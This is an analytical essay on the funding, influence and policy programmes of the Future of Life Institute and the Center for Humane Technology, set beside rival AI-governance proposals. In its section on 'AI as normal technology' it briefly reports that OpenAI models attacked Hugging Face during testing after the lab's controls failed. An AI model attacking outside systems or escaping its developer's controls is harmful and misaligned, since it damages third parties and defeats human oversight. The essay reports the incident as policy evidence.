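Nearly all of FLI's money comes from one gift. In 2021 Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, gave the institute a holding of Shiba Inu, a joke cryptocurrency, worth $665.8 million on paper. That figure is badly out of date, though writers still quote it as FLI's endowment. ProPublica's *Future Of Life Institute*, a page of data from the institute's tax filings, lists net assets of $537 million at the end of 2021 and $11.6 million a year later. In 2022 FLI spent $379 million, mostly on grants, and lost another $90 million selling assets.

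Much of the money seems to have stayed within a family of related charities. One of them, the Lightcone Foundation, took in $163.3 million in 2022 and held $147.7 million at the end of that year, according to Siviq, a site that republishes tax filings. In 2025 Lightcone gave FLI $45.2 million, about 99% of FLI's revenue, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Financial Statements*. Aguirre, FLI's chief executive, also sits on Lightcone's board, so he helps govern the donor that FLI depends on.

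FLI's spending rose from $17.4 million in 2024 to $46.2 million in 2025. It gave $26.7 million of the 2025 total to other charities and spent more on marketing and communications ($5.8 million) than on payroll ($5 million).

This arrangement is legal, and it means FLI doesn't have to please a billionaire every year. Buterin "has no formal or informal role in our decision-making", according to FLI's *Finances*. FLI also refuses money from governments, Big Tech and any company trying to build artificial general intelligence, including Anthropic and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI. So Musk's early donations, which critics of the 2023 pause letter often mentioned, are a poor guide to who funds FLI now.

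Jaan Tallinn, a past donor, has a vote as one of FLI's five directors and is under the same conflict-of-interest policy as the others. He also led a $124 million investment round in Anthropic in 2021, and Anthropic ranks first in FLI's AI Safety Index. Readers of the Index should know about his investment, but there is no sign that it earned the company kinder treatment. Outside experts give the grades, and FLI's leaders have signed a statement against Anthropic.

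Independence from donors also makes FLI less accountable to outsiders. A union that ignores its members loses their dues, and a charity that relies on small donations has to keep its donors interested. If FLI's directors are wrong about banning superintelligence, hardly anyone outside can make them reconsider. The board is also not entirely separate from the staff, since in 2025 FLI paid its directors $470,826 through the payroll and $333,185 in consulting fees.

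FLI's grant-making has embarrassed it at least once. In January 2023 the Swedish magazine Expo reported that FLI had offered $100,000 to a foundation set up by Nya Dagbladet, a far-right online newspaper. Tegmark replied that FLI had at first favored the proposal but later rejected it. FLI could have checked the newspaper before making the offer, but Tegmark said that staff did so some months afterward and only then learned of its views.

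### CHT's money

CHT is much smaller and has to raise money continually. In the year to June 2024 it took in $3.6 million and spent $6.3 million, according to ProPublica's *Center For Humane Technology*. It could afford the gap because it had received $9.5 million the year before. The following year, its revenue and spending were both about $5.8 million, and it had 22 employees, according to Siviq.

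Grantable's *Center for Humane Technology*, compiled from grantmakers' tax filings, traces $10 million given to the center by 61 funders between 2020 and 2025. The largest were the Silicon Valley Community Foundation ($1.9 million), the Lavin Family Foundation and George Soros's Foundation to Promote Open Society ($1 million each), the National Philanthropic Trust ($860,000) and the Omidyar Network ($800,000). InfluenceWatch, a site run by the conservative Capital Research Center, describes the funders as "left-of-center nonprofits" on its page *Center for Humane Technology*.

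That description fits some of them, but it doesn't show that the donors changed anything in the roadmap. Parts of CHT's programme also have conservative support. Josh Hawley, for example, co-sponsored the AI LEAD Act.

A better objection is that the filings leave most of CHT's donors unidentified. The Silicon Valley Community Foundation and the National Philanthropic Trust, which together supplied over a quarter of the traceable grants, largely pass on money from account holders whom the filings don't name. The traceable grants are also only about a third of the $29 million in contributions CHT reported over six tax years. Gifts from individuals don't appear in grantmakers' filings, and recent grants appear late. A technology executive could be one of CHT's main donors, and these filings wouldn't show it.

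Donors can openly influence a charity's work by restricting what their money is for. The Packard Foundation's *Center for Humane Technology* describes a three-year, $600,000 grant from 2025. CHT can spend $450,000 as it likes, but the other $150,000 is for a map of promising ways to change how companies develop technology. In June 2025, restrictions of this kind covered about 15% of CHT's net assets. Donors probably have more influence when they decide whether to renew a grant, but a tax filing can't show whether CHT softened a position to keep its funding.

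### What the industry spends

The groups' supporters reply that the companies have far more money.

| Who spent it | Period | Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| CHT | Year to June 2025 | $5.8 million | Everything |
| FLI | 2025 | $46.2 million | Everything, including $26.7 million in grants |
| Meta | July–September 2026 | $5.9 million | Federal lobbying |
| Meta, Alphabet, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic | April–June 2026 | About $18.7 million | Federal lobbying |
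| All clients of Washington lobbying firms | 2025 | Almost $130 million | Lobbying related to AI |
| Two networks of AI political committees | 2026 primaries | $50.7 million | Supporting or opposing candidates |

In three months, Meta spent about as much on federal lobbyists as CHT spends on everything in a year. Meta's figure comes from *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026). Issue One, a group that campaigns to reduce the influence of money in politics, supplied the figures for the six companies and counted 111 lobbyists working for Alphabet alone. The industry's spending is also growing. POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* reported a spike in the third quarter of 2026, as companies faced criticism from both parties.

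FLI is at less of a disadvantage. Excluding grants to other charities, it spent $19.5 million in 2025, slightly more than those six companies spent on federal lobbying in one quarter. At that rate, the six would outspend it roughly four to one over a full year. But their lobbyists also work on taxes, privacy and trade, whereas FLI concentrates on AI.

The $130 million figure from Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* is a better measure of lobbying on AI itself, but it combines spending by clients who may want opposite things.

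The election money came from two opposing networks, Leading the Future and Public First. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive gave Public First $1 million. The two networks spent $21.3 million of their $50.7 million on one Democratic primary in New York, supporting or opposing Alex Bores, a sponsor of the RAISE Act. They spent little on contested races in the general election.

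Most of the Republicans whom AI committees backed in November lost, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Public First called this "a crushing blow". Many of those candidates might have lost anyway in such a good year for Democrats.

### Who chose them?

In a 2020 essay, "The Prodigal Techbro", the technology writer Maria Farrell complained about executives who turn against the companies that made them rich. They get book deals and newspaper columns, she wrote, while activists who criticised the same companies for years struggle to find work. She wished these men well but asked why they should also receive "the mantle of moral and expert authority".

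The description fits Tristan Harris fairly well. At least four of the five directors in CHT's latest filing also made their careers in technology, at Change.org, NationBuilder, the lending site Kiva and the software company Anaconda. Teachers or parents might have noticed different problems.

Former insiders know things that outsiders can't easily find out, such as how casually a design team decides when a phone should buzz. But Harris left Google in 2015, long before companies sold the chatbots that CHT wants to regulate. His inside knowledge is of how companies capture attention. CHT's best evidence on chatbots comes from bereaved families and their children's chat logs.

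FLI cites polls and signatures as proof of public support. These show that many people agree with its statements, not that they chose FLI to represent them. The Pro-Human AI Coalition, which Aguirre helped to found, goes further with its slogan, "Big AI has lobbyists. Humanity has a Coalition," implying that it represents humanity, which had no say in the matter. The coalition's steering committee consists of FLI, the Canadian research institute Mila, the Omidyar Network, Project Liberty and Ergo Impact.

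The groups' critics have a good case against the claim to speak for humanity, but their case against the groups' right to speak is weak. Advocacy groups are rarely elected, AI companies aren't elected either, and legislators are free to ignore both. Being unelected matters more when a group takes on public work, as FLI did in Florida, but an elected governor invited FLI in and can end the arrangement.

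### Do the warnings repeat company hype?

In 2021 the historian Lee Vinsel coined the word "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts a company's boasts and merely calls the result frightening. For example, when an advertising company says its software can make people buy anything, critics warn of mind control, although the software may barely work. In their 2025 book *The AI Con*, Alex Hanna and Emily Bender, one of the researchers who objected to FLI's pause letter, extended the argument to AI. They argue that people who fear superintelligence accept the same inflated claims about AI as people who promise it.

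These scholars argue that the warnings exaggerate what AI can do and that they draw attention away from people AI is already harming.

The charge of exaggeration is less convincing than it was in 2023, when a reader could reasonably doubt that a chatbot had anything like "human-competitive intelligence". By late 2026 companies were selling agents that worked on long tasks and matched experts in many fields. FLI still relies on company claims. For example, it used Anthropic's securities filing as evidence of recursive self-improvement. But a company can be sued for misleading investors in such a filing, so it is better evidence than an advertisement or a chief executive's speech.

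The 2026 programmes are a good answer to the charge that talk of catastrophe distracts from other harms. Only one of CHT's seven principles, on international limits, is mainly about catastrophe. The others deal with product safety, liability, children's well-being, work, rights and concentrated power. FLI's declaration covers addictive chatbots, monopolies and AI that poses as a therapist, as well as superintelligence. Experiments also suggest that reading about extinction doesn't make people less worried about discrimination or misinformation.

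FLI's campaigns show its priorities more clearly than its written statements do. Its largest campaign of 2025 was for a prohibition on superintelligence, and its September 2026 requests to governments concentrated on licences, liability and dangerous capabilities. Timnit Gebru and her co-authors wanted action on exploitative labour practices, and FLI has put much less effort into that.

The programmes also have a noticeable gap, as none of CHT's seven principles or FLI's five themes is specifically about data centres, the subject of much of the public anger that Sledge described. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen told him that companies had "underestimated how much the public despises the data center buildout". The programmes' headings also include little about household electricity bills that rise because of a nearby data centre.

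### From Bannon to the unions

FLI's coalition ranges from Steve Bannon to the American Federation of Teachers, so its members might not be able to agree on anything more detailed than the declaration.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls it an "incompletely theorized agreement" when people agree on an abstract principle but disagree about what it requires, or agree on a particular decision for different reasons. The declaration is mostly an agreement on principles. Passing a law requires agreement on a decision, but its supporters can have different reasons.

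Congress came close to a decision of that kind in July 2013, when the House voted on a proposal to stop the National Security Agency from collecting Americans' phone records in bulk. The proposal drew support from libertarian Republicans who distrusted the government and liberal Democrats who feared for civil rights. It failed by 205 votes to 217, with 94 Republicans and 111 Democrats in favour. Two years later Congress passed a law that ended bulk collection.

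Some of FLI's principles could attract support in the same way. A pastor and a union official may both oppose legal personhood for AI, the pastor because he thinks only humans have souls and the official because she doesn't want employers to avoid responsibility by blaming software. The Senate's 99–1 vote against blocking state AI laws also united people with different reasons, and they only had to agree to stop something.

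FLI's coalition is likely to split over who gets the money if AI replaces workers. The AFL-CIO's technology institute has already asked for stronger bargaining rights, which many conservative signatories would oppose. Payments to displaced workers would revive old arguments about taxes and welfare. FLI can probably keep the coalition together to support prohibitions but not an economic programme.

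### Alarmism and China

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, whose firm helps fund Leading the Future, argued in "Why AI Will Save the World" (2023) that fear of AI is a moral panic. He divided the panic's supporters into "Baptists", who sincerely believe in the danger, and "bootleggers", who expect to profit from regulation. He thought the greatest risk was that China would dominate AI. In August 2025 David Sacks, then a White House adviser, wrote that "the Doomer narratives were wrong", because no company's model had improved itself and left the rest behind.

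CHT's past predictions give mixed support to the charge of alarmism. Harris and Raskin made a bad forecast in their talk *The A.I. Dilemma* when they said that 2024 would be "the last human election", because whoever had more computing power would win. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, later examined 78 political uses of AI in elections around the world and found that half involved no intent to deceive, and that people could have made the deceptive ones cheaply without AI. But Harris and Raskin also warned in the talk that companies would compete for intimacy with users, and the lawsuits over teenagers' suicides have made that warning look prescient.

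Sacks's argument has weakened since he made it, because Anthropic now says that AI may soon dramatically accelerate AI development. That idea was easier to dismiss in 2025, although it isn't the runaway process Sacks was mocking.

The objection about China is serious against a cap on training that only American companies obey, which is why Aguirre makes his cap conditional on other countries. It hardly applies to rules on chatbots for teenagers, because China has proposed stricter rules than California's SB 243, and any slowdown they caused would affect its own AI industry. Draft rules for human-like AI, published by China's internet regulator in December 2025, would require a reminder after two hours of continuous use, a human to take over when a user talks about suicide, and a guardian's consent before a minor could use AI for emotional companionship.

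### Age checks and free speech

Civil-liberties groups often share CHT's dislike of data collection, so its support for age checks worries them. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, which defends privacy and free speech online, calls age verification systems "surveillance systems". Someone has to handle the proof of age, and may store it. In October 2025 the chat service Discord said hackers might have obtained photos of about 70,000 users' identity documents. Some of those users had sent the photos to appeal a decision about their age.

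The courts have not settled how far age checks can go. In June 2025 the Supreme Court allowed Texas to require them on pornographic websites. That December a federal judge blocked another Texas law, which required them in app stores, and compared it to making a bookshop check every customer's age at the door. Chatbots are more like the bookshop than the pornographic websites, because most of what they produce is lawful for a 14-year-old to read. California's system of unverified ages avoids collecting documents but is easy to cheat.

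A 2011 Supreme Court ruling is a further obstacle to limits on what a chatbot may say to minors. The Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to children. The majority held that children have free-speech rights too, and that the state's studies showed at most a correlation between games and aggression. A company fighting a ban on affectionate chatbots would cite that case and point out that the best trials of emotional dependence enrolled adults.

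CHT could reply that a game doesn't learn a child's secrets and use them to keep her playing. That difference is real, and a court might accept it as grounds for restricting tactics such as begging a user not to leave. A legislator who wanted the law to survive a court challenge would start with those tactics and wait for experimental trials with teenagers before banning chatbots from showing affection in general.

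### AI as normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor have also written the fullest alternative to FLI's programme. Their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology" compares AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society over decades.

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish what AI systems can do from how quickly people adopt them. Factories gained little from electric motors until owners redesigned the buildings around them, which took some 40 years. A hospital software company's tool for predicting sepsis missed two-thirds of cases when independent researchers tested it, and failures like this give institutions good reason to adopt such tools slowly. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect that people will have time to adapt, and that ordinary methods such as audits, restricted access and human supervision can keep AI under control.

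Some critics oppose restricting powerful models to a few organizations, an approach they call nonproliferation. They argue that as training gets cheaper, governments would need ever more intrusive enforcement, and a few companies would gain enormous power. Society would also have less practice at defending itself if a dangerous model became available anyway. These critics would rather build resilience by putting defences where the harm would happen. For example, a scammer can ask a model to write a friendly email and add a link to a fake bank later. Safeguards in the model can't detect that link, but the recipient's email provider can check it. A company that sells synthetic DNA can similarly screen its orders for dangerous sequences.

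This argument is strong on misuse but less convincing on laboratories' own research. Slow adoption by hospitals does not slow a laboratory that uses a new model the day it finishes training. When OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face during testing in July 2026, no customer had deployed them. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that Hugging Face's own defences detected the attack, as resilience requires, but OpenAI's controls had failed first.

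Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are closer to FLI than the title of their essay, "AI as Normal Technology", suggests. In November 2025 they published an article with members of the AI Futures Project, who expect superhuman AI soon. The two sides agreed that AI shouldn't control critical systems, that alignment is unsolved, and that governments should watch for a secret "intelligence explosion" inside a company. They still disagree about how likely such an explosion is, and so about how much freedom and money to give up to prevent it.

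### Programmes that start from democracy

Other programmes respond more directly to the question of who chose CHT and FLI. Danielle Allen, a political theorist at Harvard, and colleagues at her Allen Lab for Democracy Renovation published "A Roadmap for Governing AI" in 2024. They object to treating AI governance as purely defensive risk management. They draw on what Allen calls power-sharing liberalism, in which no group should be able to dominate another, and ask how AI could help people flourish. They call for large public investments in public goods, skilled government staff and democracy.

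A government with its own AI engineers could rely less on what companies, or FLI, told it. CHT also wants governments to have independent technical advice, but the Allen Lab makes public capacity central. The weakness of this approach is that rebuilding democratic institutions takes years, while a laboratory may release several models in a single year.

The Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit founded by Divya Siddarth and Saffron Huang, published "A Roadmap to Democratic AI" in 2024. The group wants ordinary people to help decide how AI systems behave, and in 2023 it tried this with Anthropic by asking roughly 1,000 Americans what rules a chatbot should follow. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes on them. About half of the ideas in the resulting list matched Anthropic's own rules. Anthropic then trained a model on the public's list. That model showed less social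 bias than one trained on the company's list and did equally well at language and mathematics.

The experiment showed that a company can turn public opinion into training rules without making a worse product. But the company decided which of the participants' proposed rules to use. When Anthropic released Claude 3 in 2024, it said it had added one principle from this research, on respecting disability rights. The public could overrule a company only if the project were backed by law.

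### AI Now's programme

The AI Now Institute, whose directors had dismissed the Senate's roadmap as no substitute for law, sees the companies' own power as the main danger. Its 2025 report *Artificial Power* describes artificial general intelligence as a mythology that companies use to win subsidies and avoid regulation. In 2023, AI Now and two other groups proposed a "zero-trust" approach, in which governments would enforce existing laws at once, write simple prohibitions, and make companies prove at every stage that their systems aren't harmful. The banned uses would include emotion recognition, predictive policing and social scoring.

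A ban on emotion recognition at work is much easier to enforce than a ban on superintelligence, because an inspector can see whether an employer uses it. AI Now also puts more trust in organised workers and local campaigns than in expert panels; for example, nurses can refuse unsafe software and a town can refuse a data centre.

AI Now agrees with CHT and FLI that companies should bear the burden of proof. The crucial disagreement is over whether superintelligence is possible. A treaty to prevent it wastes effort and flatters the companies if it is a myth. But if it is possible, a laboratory could build it even with all of AI Now's prohibitions in force.

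### The Pro-Human AI Coalition

The Pro-Human AI Coalition has more than 50 member organisations and is separate from the alliance behind FLI's declaration, despite the similar name. Its founders include Aguirre and former Los Angeles Dodgers owner Frank McCourt, who now runs Project Liberty, a campaign to give people control of their data. The coalition's projects include coordinating policy, developing campaign messages to move people "from concern to action", working with countries other than the United States and China, and creating demand for better AI.

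The coalition also plans to design an AI "stack", the layers of hardware and software that an AI service needs, that is "safe, open, and fair". FLI has mostly told companies what not to build, so this is a useful addition. But the founders could disagree over what "open" means. Aguirre wants to restrict the public release of powerful models, while many advocates of open AI take the word to mean that anyone can download the model. The coalition could avoid the conflict by opening the data standards and keeping the strongest models closed, though some members might not call that open.

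### Four questions

| Programme | What is the main danger? | Who decides? | What is banned? | What is built? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CHT | Companies that profit from careless or manipulative products | Legislatures, courts and public pressure | Dangerous and deceptive human-like design | Products that respect people's needs |
| FLI | AI that replaces people or escapes their control | Governments and an international agency, with public consent | Superintelligence and uncontrollable systems | Controllable tools |
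| AI as Normal Technology | Misuse, accidents and concentrated power | Existing regulators and the organisations that use AI | No class of model | Defences where harm would occur |
| Allen Lab | Domination, and a missed chance to improve society | Democratic institutions | Bans are not its focus | Public goods and skilled government |
| Collective Intelligence Project | A few people choosing AI's values for everyone | Representative groups of the public | Nothing in advance | Ways for people to set AI's rules |
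| AI Now | Corporate power | Workers, communities and governments | Uses such as emotion recognition and predictive policing | Worker power and technology for public needs |
| Pro-Human AI Coalition | A handful of corporations deciding for everyone | Its members, working with governments | No specific ban | A safe and open AI stack |

Suppose a company trains a model that finds dangerous flaws in hospital software faster than any human expert. FLI would want a regulator to have approved the training and to demand a safety case before release. Narayanan and Kapoor would want the people who protect hospital software to get the model quickly, with money to fix the flaws it finds. The Allen Lab would want the government to employ engineers who could do this work, while the Collective Intelligence Project might ask a representative group of citizens who should have access first. AI Now would make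 the company prove the model was safe, and CHT would make the company pay if a careless release led to an attack.

A government could combine most of these measures by licensing the model, lending it to hospitals, hiring its own engineers and leaving the company liable. It would still have to side with either FLI or Narayanan and Kapoor on whether to let anyone download the model. FLI's restrictions would save lives if attackers could use the model within hours and hospitals needed months to install fixes, but they would mostly hold back defenders if attackers already had something nearly as good.
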